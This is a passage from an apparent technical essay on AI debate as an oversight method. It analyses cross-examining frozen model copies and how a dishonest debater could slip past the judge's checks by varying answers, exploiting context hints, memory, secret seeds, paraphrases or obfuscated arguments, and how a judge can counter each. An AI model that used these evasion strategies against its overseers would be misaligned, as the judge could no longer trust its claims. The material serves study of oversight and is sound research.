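Alice also can't escape detection by changing her answers gradually. The chain of 1,024 variables had to start at 0, end at 1 and never change. If her copies answer 1 with a probability that rises slowly along the chain, neighbouring variables have almost the same probability. But near the middle each copy is in effect flipping its own coin, so two copies asked about neighbouring variables disagree about half the time.

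One failed check doesn't prove that Alice is dishonest, because honest copies make mistakes too. Suppose the formula can be satisfied and each honest copy gives a wrong or unusable answer with probability at most e. A check involves three copies, so it fails with probability at most 3e. If Alice is dishonest, checks on the right clause fail with probability at least 1/8. By counting failures, the judge can tell an honest Alice from a dishonest one whenever 3e is less than 1/8, so e must be below 1/24, or about 4.2%.

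With e at 1%, for example, the judge could run 200 checks and rule against Alice if 14 or more fail. An honest Alice would then lose at most about 0.3% of the time, and a dishonest one would win at most about 0.4% of the time. The judge needs far more checks when e is near the limit. With e at 4%, it takes roughly 90,000 to keep both kinds of mistake down to 1%.

The limit on e is looser if the copies' only mistakes are wrong values. At least one of the three parts of a true clause is true, and the clause can appear false only if the copy that is asked about that part gives the wrong value. An honest check therefore fails with probability at most e, and any e below 1/8 is low enough.

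Sampling doesn't raise the upper limit either, as long as the judge questions only Alice. The machine that guesses her strategy can use a rounded probability for each entry instead of a bit, then compute her chance of winning against Bob's best play.

The 1/8 bound assumes that the copies sample their answers independently, which fails if they can all read the same secret random bits. It also assumes that the judge needs only three answers. A clause that contains a human judgement about a 100-bit question needs 103, so the same reasoning guarantees Bob a success rate of only 1/2<sup>103</sup>. For such clauses, Bob needs a way to penalise copies whose answers vary at all. If each copy gave its more likely answer 99% of the time, all 103 would do so in about 36% of checks. But an honest Alice would then need an error rate of around one in a thousand, since a single wrong bit can change the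 question that the human answers.

### Ten answers, one of them shown

The 2020 rule does punish variation, but it does so without counting. If a copy gives one of two answers with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, ten copies contradict each other with probability

1 − p<sup>10</sup> − (1 − p)<sup>10</sup>.

If ten copies answer the same yes/no question independently and each answer is split 60/40, the chance that at least two disagree is 99%, so a debater who tries to keep two meanings open will probably be caught. An honest debater's copies also disagree 10% of the time if each errs 1% of the time, and 40% of the time if each errs 5% of the time.

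| How each copy answers | Ten answers contain a contradiction | At least three of the ten disagree with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 60% one way, 40% the other | 99% | 82% |
| Honest, with 5% errors | 40% | 1% |
| Honest, with 1% errors | 10% | 0.01% |

A judge who sees only the answer Bob picked can't tell a six-to-four split from a single error. Showing the judge all ten answers, or the count, would mostly solve this problem. If the judge ignored contradictions with fewer than three dissenting answers, Bob would still catch the 60/40 debater 82% of the time, and an honest debater with 5% errors would be at risk only about 1% of the time.

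The counts matter even more because Bob can keep asking questions. If he asks 20 different questions ten times each, copies with a 1% error rate will give him at least one wrong answer with probability 87%. In the comments on the 2020 write-up, a reader raised a similar problem with a version of the rule for human teams, since a debater could ask something so obscure that honest teammates would answer it differently. Another commenter pointed out that "dog" and "canine" are different strings but may be the same answer, so someone has to decide which differences count.

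Since Bob chooses the question, an honest Alice needs a low error rate on every question he might pick, not just a low average. Real systems are much less stable on some questions than on others. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) repeatedly asked an agent the same factual questions and varied the size of the document collection it searched. At one intermediate size, the agent's repeated answers disagreed on 30% of the questions whose answer had changed between the smallest and the largest collection, but on only 8.89% of the others. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 switched between options A and B on almost every sample when answering a multiple-choice question about being disconnected. The paper includes this example because of its unusually high variance, but it shows that a copy's answers can be split close to 50/50 without any plan to deceive.

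Some questions have no single answer that a debater could give consistently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) treat human judgement as random and have Alice state a probability. Suppose she says that three quarters of people would find a methodological flaw in a study. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks many people and compares her figure with the share who find a flaw.

If Bob accepts Alice's probability, the debaters use it to draw an answer and continue. Each asks a copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1, and they add the two numbers, subtracting 1 if the total exceeds 1. The answer is yes if the result is at most Alice's probability. The result is evenly distributed as long as one of the two numbers is, so a dishonest debater can't bias the draw.

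With this protocol, the honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate increases the margin. But errors of about 1/T in each of T steps can add up to a wrong result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the final probability changes by less than K times the largest change in the human probabilities. Even when K is 1, settling one disputed judgement takes about 20 million human answers by their formula.

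### Majority votes and near ties

Another way to deal with slips is to ask several copies and take a majority vote. Suppose that there are two possible answers and their probabilities differ by Δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent draws, a vote among m copies picks the less likely answer with probability at most

exp(−mΔ<sup>2</sup>/2).

If the copies split 60/40, Δ is 0.2, and 231 copies are enough to bring this below 1%. A 51/49 split requires about 23,000 copies.

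*BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that, even with early stopping, certifying the majority between two answers with error probability δ takes, on average, at least a constant times ln(1/δ)/Δ<sup>2</sup> draws. Halving the gap Δ therefore quadruples this minimum. The paper's method can decline to answer when its budget looks too small for the gap. On school mathematics problems, with a small language model, it drew 22.3% fewer samples than a fixed vote of eight but declined 18.8% of the questions.

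Liu and colleagues stress that a vote finds the model's most common answer, which may be wrong. This isn't a problem in cross-examination, because the judge wants to know what Alice has committed herself to, whether or not it is true.

If a dishonest Alice keeps her copies close to 50/50, finding her majority answer could take more samples than the judge can draw. The judge doesn't have to find it, because the rounding argument gives Bob his 1/8 even when every copy is tied. Small votes are enough to protect honest debaters from their copies' errors. Three copies that each err 5% of the time produce a wrong majority only 0.7% of the time, and a vote of seven turns an error rate of 20% into 3.3%, which is below 1/24. A vote among an odd number of copies doesn't help a dishonest Alice, because the answer that one copy is more likely to give is also more likely to win the vote. The judge can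 therefore replace each answer in a check with a small vote and keep the 1/8 bound.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

A developer might prefer to remove the randomness by setting the model's temperature to zero. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, and at zero the model always takes the token with the highest score. In practice its answers still vary. In September 2025, Horace He and others at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. The lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

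The differences come from rounding. Computers store such numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the result. On a computer, (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, but 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in a batch. Its kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, add numbers in an order that depends on the batch size. The same batch always gives the same result, but a user can't control how many other people are sending requests. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model outputs.

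Everything the model writes afterwards builds on that token. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran the same requests alone and in changing batches. The two versions typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but soon after the first difference they had little in common. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found the largest effects in models that reason at length before answering. A copy that thinks for a thousand tokens before giving a one-bit answer is therefore more exposed to these differences than one that answers at once.

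Frozen copies can also vary because they all start from the same transcript, and servers commonly save and reuse the intermediate results for a shared beginning. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect on models that use software tools over several steps, with temperature zero, a fixed seed and one request at a time. Repeated runs without reuse matched in every token, but reuse changed one model's output in 37.4% of tasks when its weights were stored in 16 bits each, and in 82.5% when they were stored in 4 bits. Two copies of Alice could therefore give different answers just because the server reused saved results for one and not the other.

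### What seeds and deterministic kernels secure

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes separate remedies for the random draws and the rounding. A fixed seed, the number that starts a random-number generator, makes the draws repeatable, and kernels that add in the same order regardless of batch size do the same for the arithmetic. With such kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

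If the temperature is above zero, the copy needs both a fixed seed and identical arithmetic to repeat its answers reliably. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), two parties ran the same model with the same seed but without identical arithmetic, and just over 98% of the tokens matched. SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, can provide both. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), it adds random noise computed from the seed to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The same input and seed then always give the same answer, at any temperature.

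In 2025, this made SGLang take about a third longer on average. Gond and colleagues found a worse case, in which one request that needed a repeatable answer slowed a batch of eleven by more than half. Newer methods are faster. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the shape of each computation constant and processes 15% to 324% more tokens per second than kernels whose results don't depend on batch size.

A "deterministic" setting doesn't always make a model's scores reproducible. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared models' raw scores bit by bit. The deterministic mode of vLLM, another common program, passed every test with the model Llama 3.1 8B, but with Gemma 3 4B it failed all 90 comparisons in which the server split the same prompt into pieces of different sizes. Qin and colleagues built a system with a machine-checked proof that such choices don't affect the scores, and its scores matched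 in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

If the random draws and the arithmetic are repeatable, Alice's copies form a fixed table, and the original proof applies again. But if the system fixes the seed before Bob names a clause, an honest Alice is worse off than before, because her occasional slips become permanent errors in the table. With 2<sup>300</sup> variables and an error rate of 1%, the table would almost certainly violate some clause, and a Bob who knows the table could defeat a true claim every time by naming that clause. The system should instead draw a new seed for each copy after Bob has chosen. He then can't predict the slips, and counting failures protects Alice as before. If the system records the seeds, anyone can later rerun the copies and confirm that they gave the answers the judge saw.

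Determinism also guarantees the same answer only when the question has exactly the same wording. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, rephrased factual and mathematical questions without changing their meaning and put them to 13 older models, up to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with no random sampling. In the worst case, 47% of the sets of equivalent questions received conflicting answers. This doesn't affect the NEXP proof, where the judge asks for every variable in the same words. But the 2020 rules let Bob write the questions himself, so he can phrase the same question in ten ways, and an honest Alice may contradict herself even if her copies are deterministic.

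## What changes when the copy's answers depend on context?

A copy's answer can depend on everything in its prompt, including the wording of the question. Suppose a copy answers f(v, c), where v is the variable the judge asks about and c is everything else in the prompt. If c is fixed or depends only on v, each variable has a single answer, f(v, c(v)), so the answers form a table with one entry for each v. But if c also depends on the clause Bob has named, one variable can have several values, and the soundness proof fails.

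Fortnow and colleagues included the verifier's earlier messages in each question to the table, so the same words can have one answer as a first question and another as a third. The 2020 rules create similar histories because Bob may freeze Alice just after a cross-examination answer and ask a follow-up. The follow-up is a longer question with its own entry. Bob makes a mistake only if he compares its answer with one from a copy that had a different history and treats both as answers to the same question.

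### Hints about the clause under test

The chain of 1,024 variables, which must start at 0, end at 1 and never change, shows how little a copy needs to learn from the question. No single table satisfies all 1,025 constraints. But if each question mentions the constraint being tested, the copies can satisfy each one separately by answering 1 for v<sub>1024</sub> when the judge is testing whether the chain ends at 1, and 0 otherwise. Alice then wins whichever constraint Bob names.

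One bit of context is enough to ensure that Alice never loses. Suppose the prompt reveals only whether the constraint's number is odd or even. Leaving out any one constraint makes the rest of the chain satisfiable, so one table satisfies all the odd-numbered constraints and another satisfies all the even-numbered ones. The copies answer from the table that matches the prompt.

Under the 2020 rules Bob writes the questions, so he can leave out most hints, but natural wording tends to contain them. In the iceberg debate he might ask, "You say the water spills over. Does 'displacement' include the air?" This encourages the copy to say yes, because that reading makes the step to spilling water valid. Asking "You say the displacement increases. Does it include the air?" encourages it to say no. To ask neutrally, Bob would ask about the word without saying which step he doubts. He could also ask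 both leading questions and show the judge the conflicting answers, so hints he controls are less dangerous than hints he doesn't know about.

The system may add such hints itself, for example through a question number or time stamp that can show a copy how far the debate has gone. Babai and colleagues noted that even the timing of messages might give provers information. Their remedy was to have the length of the input determine in advance who sends each message, to whom and when. A debate system could likewise put every question into the same template and set the copy's clock to the freeze point.

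The question still has to include some context. In the comments on the write-up by Barnes and colleagues, a reader imagined an honest argument in which x is 2 in one place and 4 in another because the debater squares it in between. "What is x?" has no right answer there unless the question specifies the place, as in "What is x in line 3?"

### Predicting the rest of the debate

A copy that gets no hints may still guess where the debate will go. Another reader raised this objection to a version of the rule for people, who can't be copied. In that version, Alice and Bob each have a partner who leaves the room. If Bob suspects that Alice has adapted an answer to later events, her partner answers the same question after seeing the debate only up to the point the question concerns. Bob's partner then sees the whole debate and both answers, and Bob's team wins if Bob's partner can tell which answer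 came from Alice's partner. The reader pointed out that Alice's partner could avoid being identified by predicting the debate and giving the answer that suits Alice now.

Prediction doesn't help a frozen copy against a Bob who knows the table. The copy can base its prediction only on the question and what Alice knew at the freeze point, so its answer is still an entry in the table. The soundness proof covers every possible table, even one prepared by a perfect forecaster. Even if Alice's copies know that Bob always names the lowest-numbered constraint that the table breaks, they can't produce a table that satisfies the constraint he names, because he chooses only from those the table breaks.

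In the example of the machine that adds 3 at each step, Alice's copies gave 12, 15 and 19 for steps 4, 5 and 6, so the error was between steps 5 and 6. Suppose the copy asked about step 5 foresees Bob's attack and answers 16 instead. Adding 3 to 16 correctly gives 19, but adding 3 to 12 doesn't give 16, so Bob attacks the error between steps 4 and 5.

Prediction does help Alice if Bob's choice doesn't depend on the table. If he only tests the first hundred links of the chain, Alice can put the break at link 600. In the version for people, Alice's partner has to guess which line of attack Bob will take, so Bob should avoid the obvious one.

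The reader who raised the objection preferred a rule without rewinding, in which Alice answers at once and Bob switches to another line of attack if her answer calls for it. Under this rule, Alice's partner has nothing to predict, but only the answers in the transcript bind Alice, so this kind of debate cannot decide problems outside PSPACE.

Barnes and colleagues also described a way to rewind a debate between people. If Alice's answer surprises Bob, they return to the round the question was about, she confirms her answer, and they replay the debate from there. A debate that ends without any rewinding is as good as one in which both had committed to their answers. The procedure could take exponentially long, and it depends on good faith, because a losing debater could keep sending the debate back.

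### One question in several wordings

Two phrasings of the same question have separate entries in the table, and those entries can differ. Suppose the judge calls v<sub>600</sub> "the right-hand end of link 599" in one check and "the left-hand end of link 600" in another. Alice's table can give 0 for the first phrasing and 1 for the second. Every link up to 599 then has 0 at both ends, every later link has 1 at both ends, and all 1,025 constraints pass, even though Alice fixed every answer in advance.

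In the NEXP game, the judge prevents this by using exactly one string for each variable. No program can convert every English question to a single standard wording, so an ordinary debate needs another remedy. The rules can treat the two names as separate variables and add the constraint that their values must be equal. Bob can then challenge that constraint like any other. A table that satisfied every constraint would again have to give v<sub>600</sub> one value, which is impossible.

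A debater and her partner could also pass a consistency check by answering "yes" to every question, as a commenter on the 2020 post noticed. The commenter suggested reversing questions at random, so that one is asked "Is the animal a dog?" and the other "Is the animal not a dog?" This works only if they can't tell which question was reversed.

An honest Alice now needs the consistency across wordings that Faghih and colleagues found lacking in language models. They had one model write the paraphrases, then discarded any that failed two automatic checks for equal meaning. Human annotators agreed with the checks on 92% to 98% of about 1,250 pairs, so changes of meaning explain little of the inconsistency. Paraphrasing typically moved a model's average accuracy by less than five points, because new errors and new successes largely cancelled out. But even GPT-4.1 was right on some wordings and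 not on others for many questions:

| Type of question | Share of questions on which GPT-4.1's results conflicted |
|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 30% |
| Questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 21% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 15% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 8% |

These figures are based only on whether each answer was correct, incorrect or missing, so two different wrong answers count as agreement. Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more consistent, but neither change removed the problem. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found similar inconsistency using multiple-choice questions in six wordings each. On average, a model gave different answers across the six wordings for 15% to 30% of the questions.

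When the judge counts failed checks, an honest Alice's copies can err at most about 4.2% of the time. The rates above measure something different, because they count a question as inconsistent if even one of its several wordings gets an odd answer. However, Bob also needs only one odd answer, and he can search for the wording that produces it. The benchmarks test knowledge and calculation, but a model might answer more consistently when asked what it meant by its own words.

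Models are steadier when only the order of the answer options changes. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) put each question to a model 33 times, 21 times with the options in one order and 12 times in the other. In 82.7% of question-model pairs, all 33 answers were the same. On average, listing an option first raised its share by only 2.1 percentage points. The exception was gpt-5-mini, which in one yes-or-no format favoured the option listed last by 23.3 points.

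Bob can also use the question to influence an honest copy. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) gave models one assertion from a user and another from a document, and varied their order. The models relied more on whichever assertion came immediately before the question. Bob could fit such an assertion into his 200 characters. The judge will see it in the transcript, which includes the question, but may not realise how much it affected the copy. The rules could let Alice ask another copy of herself the same question without the assertion.

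### Copies that remember earlier questions

Under the 2020 rules, every question goes to a fresh copy. A copy that stayed running could tailor each answer to its earlier ones, as a single live prover can.

A model's answers may depend on context even if the model has no plan to deceive. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested 22 open-weight models on 3,600 pairs of yes-or-no questions about 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups. One pair was "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Armstrong wrote either "Yes" or "No" into the conversation as the model's first answer and left every other token the same. This one token changed the probability of a "yes" to the second question, raising it for some pairs and lowering it for others.

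The effect depends largely on one direction in the model's internal state, a pattern of activity that the first answer strengthens. When Armstrong suppressed this direction, at most 17% of the effect remained in any model. Suppressing it everywhere except at the first token barely affected how well most of the models predicted ordinary text, but it changed two models' answers to questions asked in isolation. Using a fresh copy for every question avoids the effect without altering the model.

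Fresh copies also remove the effects of question order. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) asked models about affordable housing and randomly varied whether the questions about nearby or distant housing came first. The order changed the estimated effect of distance in all four models compared. People's answers showed no clear shift, though the study did not directly test whether models are more sensitive to order than people.

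A copy is fresh only if the system has also restored everything the copy can read. If copies can write to the same file, database or account, the first can leave information there for the second. A server that reuses saved results can also carry over traces of earlier requests.

#### Checking programs that adapt

Software testing has the same problem. *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) developed program checkers, which test a program's answer to one input by running the program on others. The checker very probably accepts the answer if the program is right on all inputs, and very probably reports a fault if the program is wrong on the input being checked. Fortnow and colleagues explain that program checkers are closely related to separated provers. A yes-or-no problem has a checker if its yes-answers and no-answers both have multi-prover proofs in which honest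 provers only have to solve other instances of the same problem.

Suppose a program is supposed to triple numbers but returns 22 for 7. A tester can check its consistency by picking a random number, say 400, and asking for the triples of 400 and 407. If the program gets both right, it returns 1,200 and 1,221, which differ by 21, so 22 must be wrong. But a program that remembers the first question can answer 1,222 to the second, which hides the error.

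Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1989), in *Program Result Checking against Adaptive Programs and in Cryptographic Settings*, took up programs that adapt to earlier questions. Kilian and Rubinfeld (1992), in *Interactive Proofs with Space Bounded Provers*, then showed how to deal with a prover that can carry a limited number of bits, s, from one question to the next. They had in mind programs that change their own later behaviour and hardware faults that develop over time. Their verifier starts with a protocol that works against a prover with no memory and does the following:

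1. Run the protocol often enough that any single fixed table would get a false claim accepted with probability at most 2<sup>−s</sup>/6. Reject if the prover fails.
2. Let m be the number of questions asked so far. Pick one of them at random and ask it again. Reject if the answer has changed.
3. Repeat step 2 until it has run 3m times, then accept.

A prover with s bits of memory is always in one of 2<sup>s</sup> states, and in each state it answers from a fixed table. After step 1, the chance that any of these tables would have passed is at most 1/6. If none would have, a prover that did pass must have switched between tables, and every table disagrees with at least one of the answers it gave. Each repeated question therefore exposes the prover with probability at least 1/m, whatever state it is in. The chance that it passes all 3m repeats is at most e<sup>−3</sup>, or about 5%. The verifier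 therefore accepts a false claim with probability below 22%, and repeating the whole procedure lowers this further.

The verifier must ask more questions when the prover has more memory. Suppose that one run of the original protocol asks 20 questions, always accepts an honest prover, and accepts a false claim from a memoryless prover at most a third of the time. If the prover has ten bits of memory, the verifier needs eight runs, or 160 questions and 480 repeats. If it has 1,000 bits, enough for a note of 125 characters, the verifier needs about 50,000 questions, including repeats. Erasing the memory takes much less work, if the developer can do it.

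The method also requires honest provers to be deterministic, as Kilian and Rubinfeld point out. A model that gives a stray answer 1% of the time would pass all 480 repeats less than 1% of the time. Tolerating a few mismatches doesn't solve this, because a cheating prover may have only one inconsistent answer among the 160. A random repeat would then find it 0.6% of the time, less often than the honest model gives a stray answer.

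Kilian and Rubinfeld have a second result that needs no repeated questions. If a prover carries s bits through each of t memory erasures, its chance of being accepted is at most 2<sup>st</sup> times that of the best prover with no memory, because a memoryless prover could guess the missing bits each time and be right throughout with probability at least 2<sup>−st</sup>. If one bit survives each of 20 erasures, the factor is about a million, so a check that a memoryless prover passes once in a billion attempts would still stop the cheating prover about 99.9% of the time. With ten bits per erasure the factor is 2<sup>200</sup>, so the bound protects only against very small leaks.

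### Different freeze points and changed models

Copies frozen at different points are different oracles, even if they have no memory and receive no hints. If the chain has no conditions on its ends, each variable only has to equal its neighbours, so all zeros and all ones are both correct assignments. An honest Alice might settle on zeros in round one and ones in round three. Copies frozen in those rounds would each give answers that satisfy every link, but a judge who asks the first for v<sub>600</sub> and the second for v<sub>601</sub> gets 0 and 1, and rules against a true claim.

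The judge should therefore take all the answers in one check from the same freeze point. Alice can also protect herself by choosing her assignment with a rule that gives the same result in every round.

When Bob wants to know what a statement meant, he should question a copy of Alice frozen just after she wrote it. In a reply to a comment on the 2020 post, one of the researchers said they define the meaning of a debater's question as what a snapshot of the debater, taken at the time of writing, would say about it. A later copy has read Bob's objections and Alice's replies, and may have adjusted the meaning to fit them. But the earlier copy will repeat any mistake that Alice has since honestly corrected. The judge needs to see when the system froze each copy, so as not to mistake a correction for a contradiction.

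A developer might also replace the model between two questions. This has the same effect as mixing freeze points, but both debaters might miss it. An update can reverse how a model responds to its earlier answers. Armstrong compared Qwen3-4B with a later release trained from the same base model, pushing each model's internal state in the direction that an earlier "yes" produces. This made a "yes" to the next question less likely for at most 49% of questions in the original and for 96% in the later release.

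In the later release, changing only the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) reversed the effect of the parts of the network that respond to the earlier answer. Freezing a copy therefore requires preserving its system prompt as well as its weights, along with the sampling settings, the serving software and the contents of any tools. If the system records the version of each with every answer, the judge can refuse to compare answers from different versions.

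## Can the honest debater find the flaw?

Bob, the honest debater, often can't find the flaw. The NEXP proof assumes that he knows every answer Alice's copies would give and can name a clause that those answers violate. But Alice may keep part of her strategy secret from him, and even when she hides nothing, finding the error may take more computing power than he has. Researchers have since designed debate protocols for honest debaters with limited computing power, but these do not reach NEXP.

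### What one copy knows about the other

Barnes and colleagues justified the assumption by making both debaters copies of one model, so that they "know everything the other knows". Bob then knows how Alice's copies would answer any question, or the probability of each answer if their answers would vary. He needs this to decide which half of a long computation to attack.

A reader of the write-up objected that identical players need not know the same things. Suppose two copies of one person each get a puzzle and race to finish first. Each could look at the other's puzzle, and even follow the other's thoughts, but the rational choice would be to work only on their own puzzle. Similarly, a debater might spend its effort on its own case and never work out the details of its opponent's.

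One respondent explained that the debaters were meant to share activations as well as weights. Weights are the numbers a network learns in training, and activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text. The debaters would then be two output layers on top of the same network, or one output layer that the system consults twice. The respondent was unsure about such details, but less sure that anything like debate would work at all.

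If training taught Bob to read Alice's activations, sharing them would show him whatever she had worked out before the freeze point, including any plan for her copies' answers. It would not give him the table, because a copy computes an entry only when someone asks for it. Bob can get any entry by questioning a copy, but if the table has 2<sup>300</sup> entries, he has to know which ones to ask for.

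### A break drawn at random

Suppose that the debaters share no activations and that Alice has a secret seed, a string of random bits that all her copies can read but Bob cannot. She uses the seed to draw a number k from 1 to 1,023. In the chain of 1,024 variables that must start at 0, end at 1 and never change, her copies answer 0 for every variable up to and including v<sub>k</sub> and 1 for the rest. The only broken constraint is the link between v<sub>k</sub> and v<sub>k+1</sub>.

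If Bob has to name a link immediately, he has a 1 in 1,023 chance of being right, and Alice gets her false claim accepted 99.9% of the time. Alice did much worse when each copy drew its own answers independently, because Bob could then always name a clause that failed at least an eighth of its checks. Here the seed fixes the whole table, so a link that passes once passes every time, and repeating the check doesn't help Bob.

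But Bob can question the copies before he names a link. He asks for v<sub>512</sub>. If the answer is 0, the chain must change somewhere after v<sub>512</sub>, and if it is 1, the change comes before. He then asks about the middle of the half that contains the change, and so on. If k is 600, his questions and the answers are:

| Variable | 512 | 768 | 640 | 576 | 608 | 592 | 600 | 604 | 602 | 601 |
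|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After ten questions he knows that v<sub>600</sub> is 0 and v<sub>601</sub> is 1. This search works against any table Alice might use, because a stretch that starts with 0 and ends with 1 must contain a 0 followed directly by a 1. A chain of 2<sup>300</sup> variables takes only 300 questions, and under the 2020 rules the search takes none of the judge's time.

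The system has to freeze the seed too. If Alice could draw a new seed between Bob's search and the judge's check, the break Bob found would no longer exist.

### Formulas that allow no such search

The chain is easy to search because each answer rules out half of the remaining links. Bob can't narrow the search this way in other formulas. *Search problems in the decision tree model* (Lovasz, Naor and colleagues, 1991) compares how many variables one must look up to confirm a solution with how many it takes to find one, with or without coin flips, and proves that the gaps can be arbitrarily large. It also proves that finding a violated clause is complete for this kind of search, meaning that the other problems can be translated into it. A violated clause with three variables takes three lookups to confirm, but there is no comparable limit on how many it takes to find.

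A seating plan shows how large the gap can be. Alice claims that she can give each of 1,025 guests their own seat in a hall with 1,024 seats. She uses her seed to draw a random plan in which exactly one pair of guests shares a seat. Bob wins if he names that pair, because the judge then asks two copies where the two guests sit and gets the same seat twice. To find the pair, Bob has to ask about both of them. Until then, every answer he gets is a different seat, as it would be in a correct plan. After q questions, the probability that he has found the pair is

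q(q − 1) / (1,025 × 1,024).

Ten questions were enough for the chain, but here they give him a chance of about 0.009%, and he needs 725 for an even chance. With 2<sup>300</sup> seats, no polynomial number of questions gives him a realistic chance, even with unlimited computing power, because he can get the information he lacks only one seat at a time.

*Exponential Separation Between Powers of Regular and General Resolution Over Parities* (2024) proves a similar result for a family of formulas with a size parameter n. The assignments come from a fixed random distribution, as they do when Alice uses a seed. Any search limited to about n<sup>1/3</sup> questions will probably fail to name a violated clause, although a search with about √n questions rarely fails.

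Secret seeds therefore defeat the short proof that uses Succinct 3SAT, but debate can still reach NEXP. The judge can instead ask Alice's copies random questions about the algebraically encoded table that Babai, Fortnow and Lund used. These questions expose a false table without Bob's help, and a seed that Alice draws before they are asked does not protect her.

In the algebraic method, the judge could not evaluate human judgement at a point such as (7, 5). Bob can help even if he doesn't know the seed. The missing value is a weighted sum of the human's answers to every possible question, and both debaters can predict those answers. They can settle the sum by splitting it repeatedly, as with the count of primes, until the human has to answer only one question.

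### When Bob knows the program

A developer could remove the secret by showing Bob the seed, but Bob might still be unable to find the error. Suppose Alice claims to give each of 2<sup>301</sup> guests a separate seat when there are only 2<sup>300</sup> seats, and her copies compute each guest's seat with a public cryptographic hash function. Many guests must share seats, and Bob knows the program that assigns them. If the hash function is secure, he would still have to try about 2<sup>150</sup> guests before finding two in the same seat. Bob knows everything Alice knows, as the 2020 argument requires, but neither of them can find the error.

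An honest Alice needs even more computing power, because she has to find a good table, not just check one. Fortnow and colleagues noted that computing the first good table in alphabetical order would take the second level of the exponential-time hierarchy, the class NEXP<sup>NP</sup>, and did not know whether less power would be enough. For problems in EXP, where there is no proof to guess, exponential-time provers are enough.

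Bob's task is much easier. If the copies answer quickly, finding a violated clause is an ordinary NP search, because he can check any candidate with three questions. But with 300-bit labels, there are up to 2<sup>903</sup> candidates.

Limits on Alice's copies also reduce what the game can settle. A real copy is a file of weights that runs for a limited time. Suppose that both the size of the file and the running time are polynomial in the length of the input. Her table may still have 2<sup>300</sup> entries, but a short program produces all of them. If Bob plays perfectly, Alice wins exactly when

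there is a short program such that, for every clause number j, the program's values make clause j true.

Problems of this form are in Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>, a class inside PSPACE, so ordinary debate can already settle them. Alice writes the program into the transcript, Bob names a clause, and the judge runs the program three times. Frozen copies of polynomial-time models therefore add nothing to what debate can settle in principle, but in practice they spare the judge from reading or running a file of billions of weights. If every table that satisfies the formula lacks a short description, Alice loses even though her claim is true.

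### Arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

Barnes and Christiano hoped that a model with limited computing power could use its compact concepts to unpack just the relevant parts of an enormous argument for the judge. In December 2020 they called this hope "overly optimistic" because of what they named obfuscated arguments. In these, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but the argument is very long, few of its steps are wrong, and neither debater knows which.

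They illustrated this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a factoring challenge. Suppose Alice claims that it has no prime factors other than itself. Bob knows that this is false, because quick tests can show that a number is composite without finding its factors. Alice supports her claim with two others, that no such factor lies below some number X and that none lies above it. She picks X so that the two claims look equally doubtful. At least one must be false, but if Bob could reliably tell which, he could use that ability to factor the number.

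Bob can present his own argument, which consists of the test result and a proof that the test is reliable. Alice replies that some step of the proof must be wrong, although she can't say which. When the debaters expand either argument far enough, they reach a single step that one of them calls correct and the other calls slightly doubtful. That step is always correct in Bob's argument and almost always correct in Alice's, so a judge who checks one step will very probably see no difference.

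Cross-examining frozen copies doesn't help here, because it solves the problem of a debater who hasn't decided what she means, and Alice's claims are already clear. Each copy answers that there is no factor in the range Bob asks about, and no two copies contradict each other. Bob still can't find the one place where Alice is wrong.

Barnes and Christiano did not think that this example would defeat debate. Bob could explain to the judge that it is much easier to find a mistake in a short proof about primality tests than to find a factor of a 617-digit number. If Alice can't find a mistake in his proof, there probably isn't one, but his failure to find a factor means very little. Barnes and Christiano were more worried about cases in which the honest and dishonest arguments look alike.

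#### A recipe for false claims

They also gave a general method for building such arguments. Alice wants to defend a false statement F. She picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and claims both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, it is the second, and otherwise it is the first. She then supports each claim in the same way with a new statement of her choice, which gives four claims, exactly one of them false. After 20 rounds there are 1,048,576 claims, still with only one false, and if Bob picks at random at every split, he has less than one chance in a million of reaching it.

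The prime-counting game has the same weakness when the debaters can only estimate, a case Barnes and colleagues described in their earlier write-up. Suppose both debaters know the exact total for a large range but have only rough estimates for its parts. Alice overstates the total by 8 and divides the excess evenly between the two halves, making each about 4 too high. Her figures are close enough to the estimates that Bob can't tell which half is worse. Twenty splits divide the range into about a million pieces, of which roughly eight contain an error, so Bob's chance of ending on one is about 1 in 130,000.

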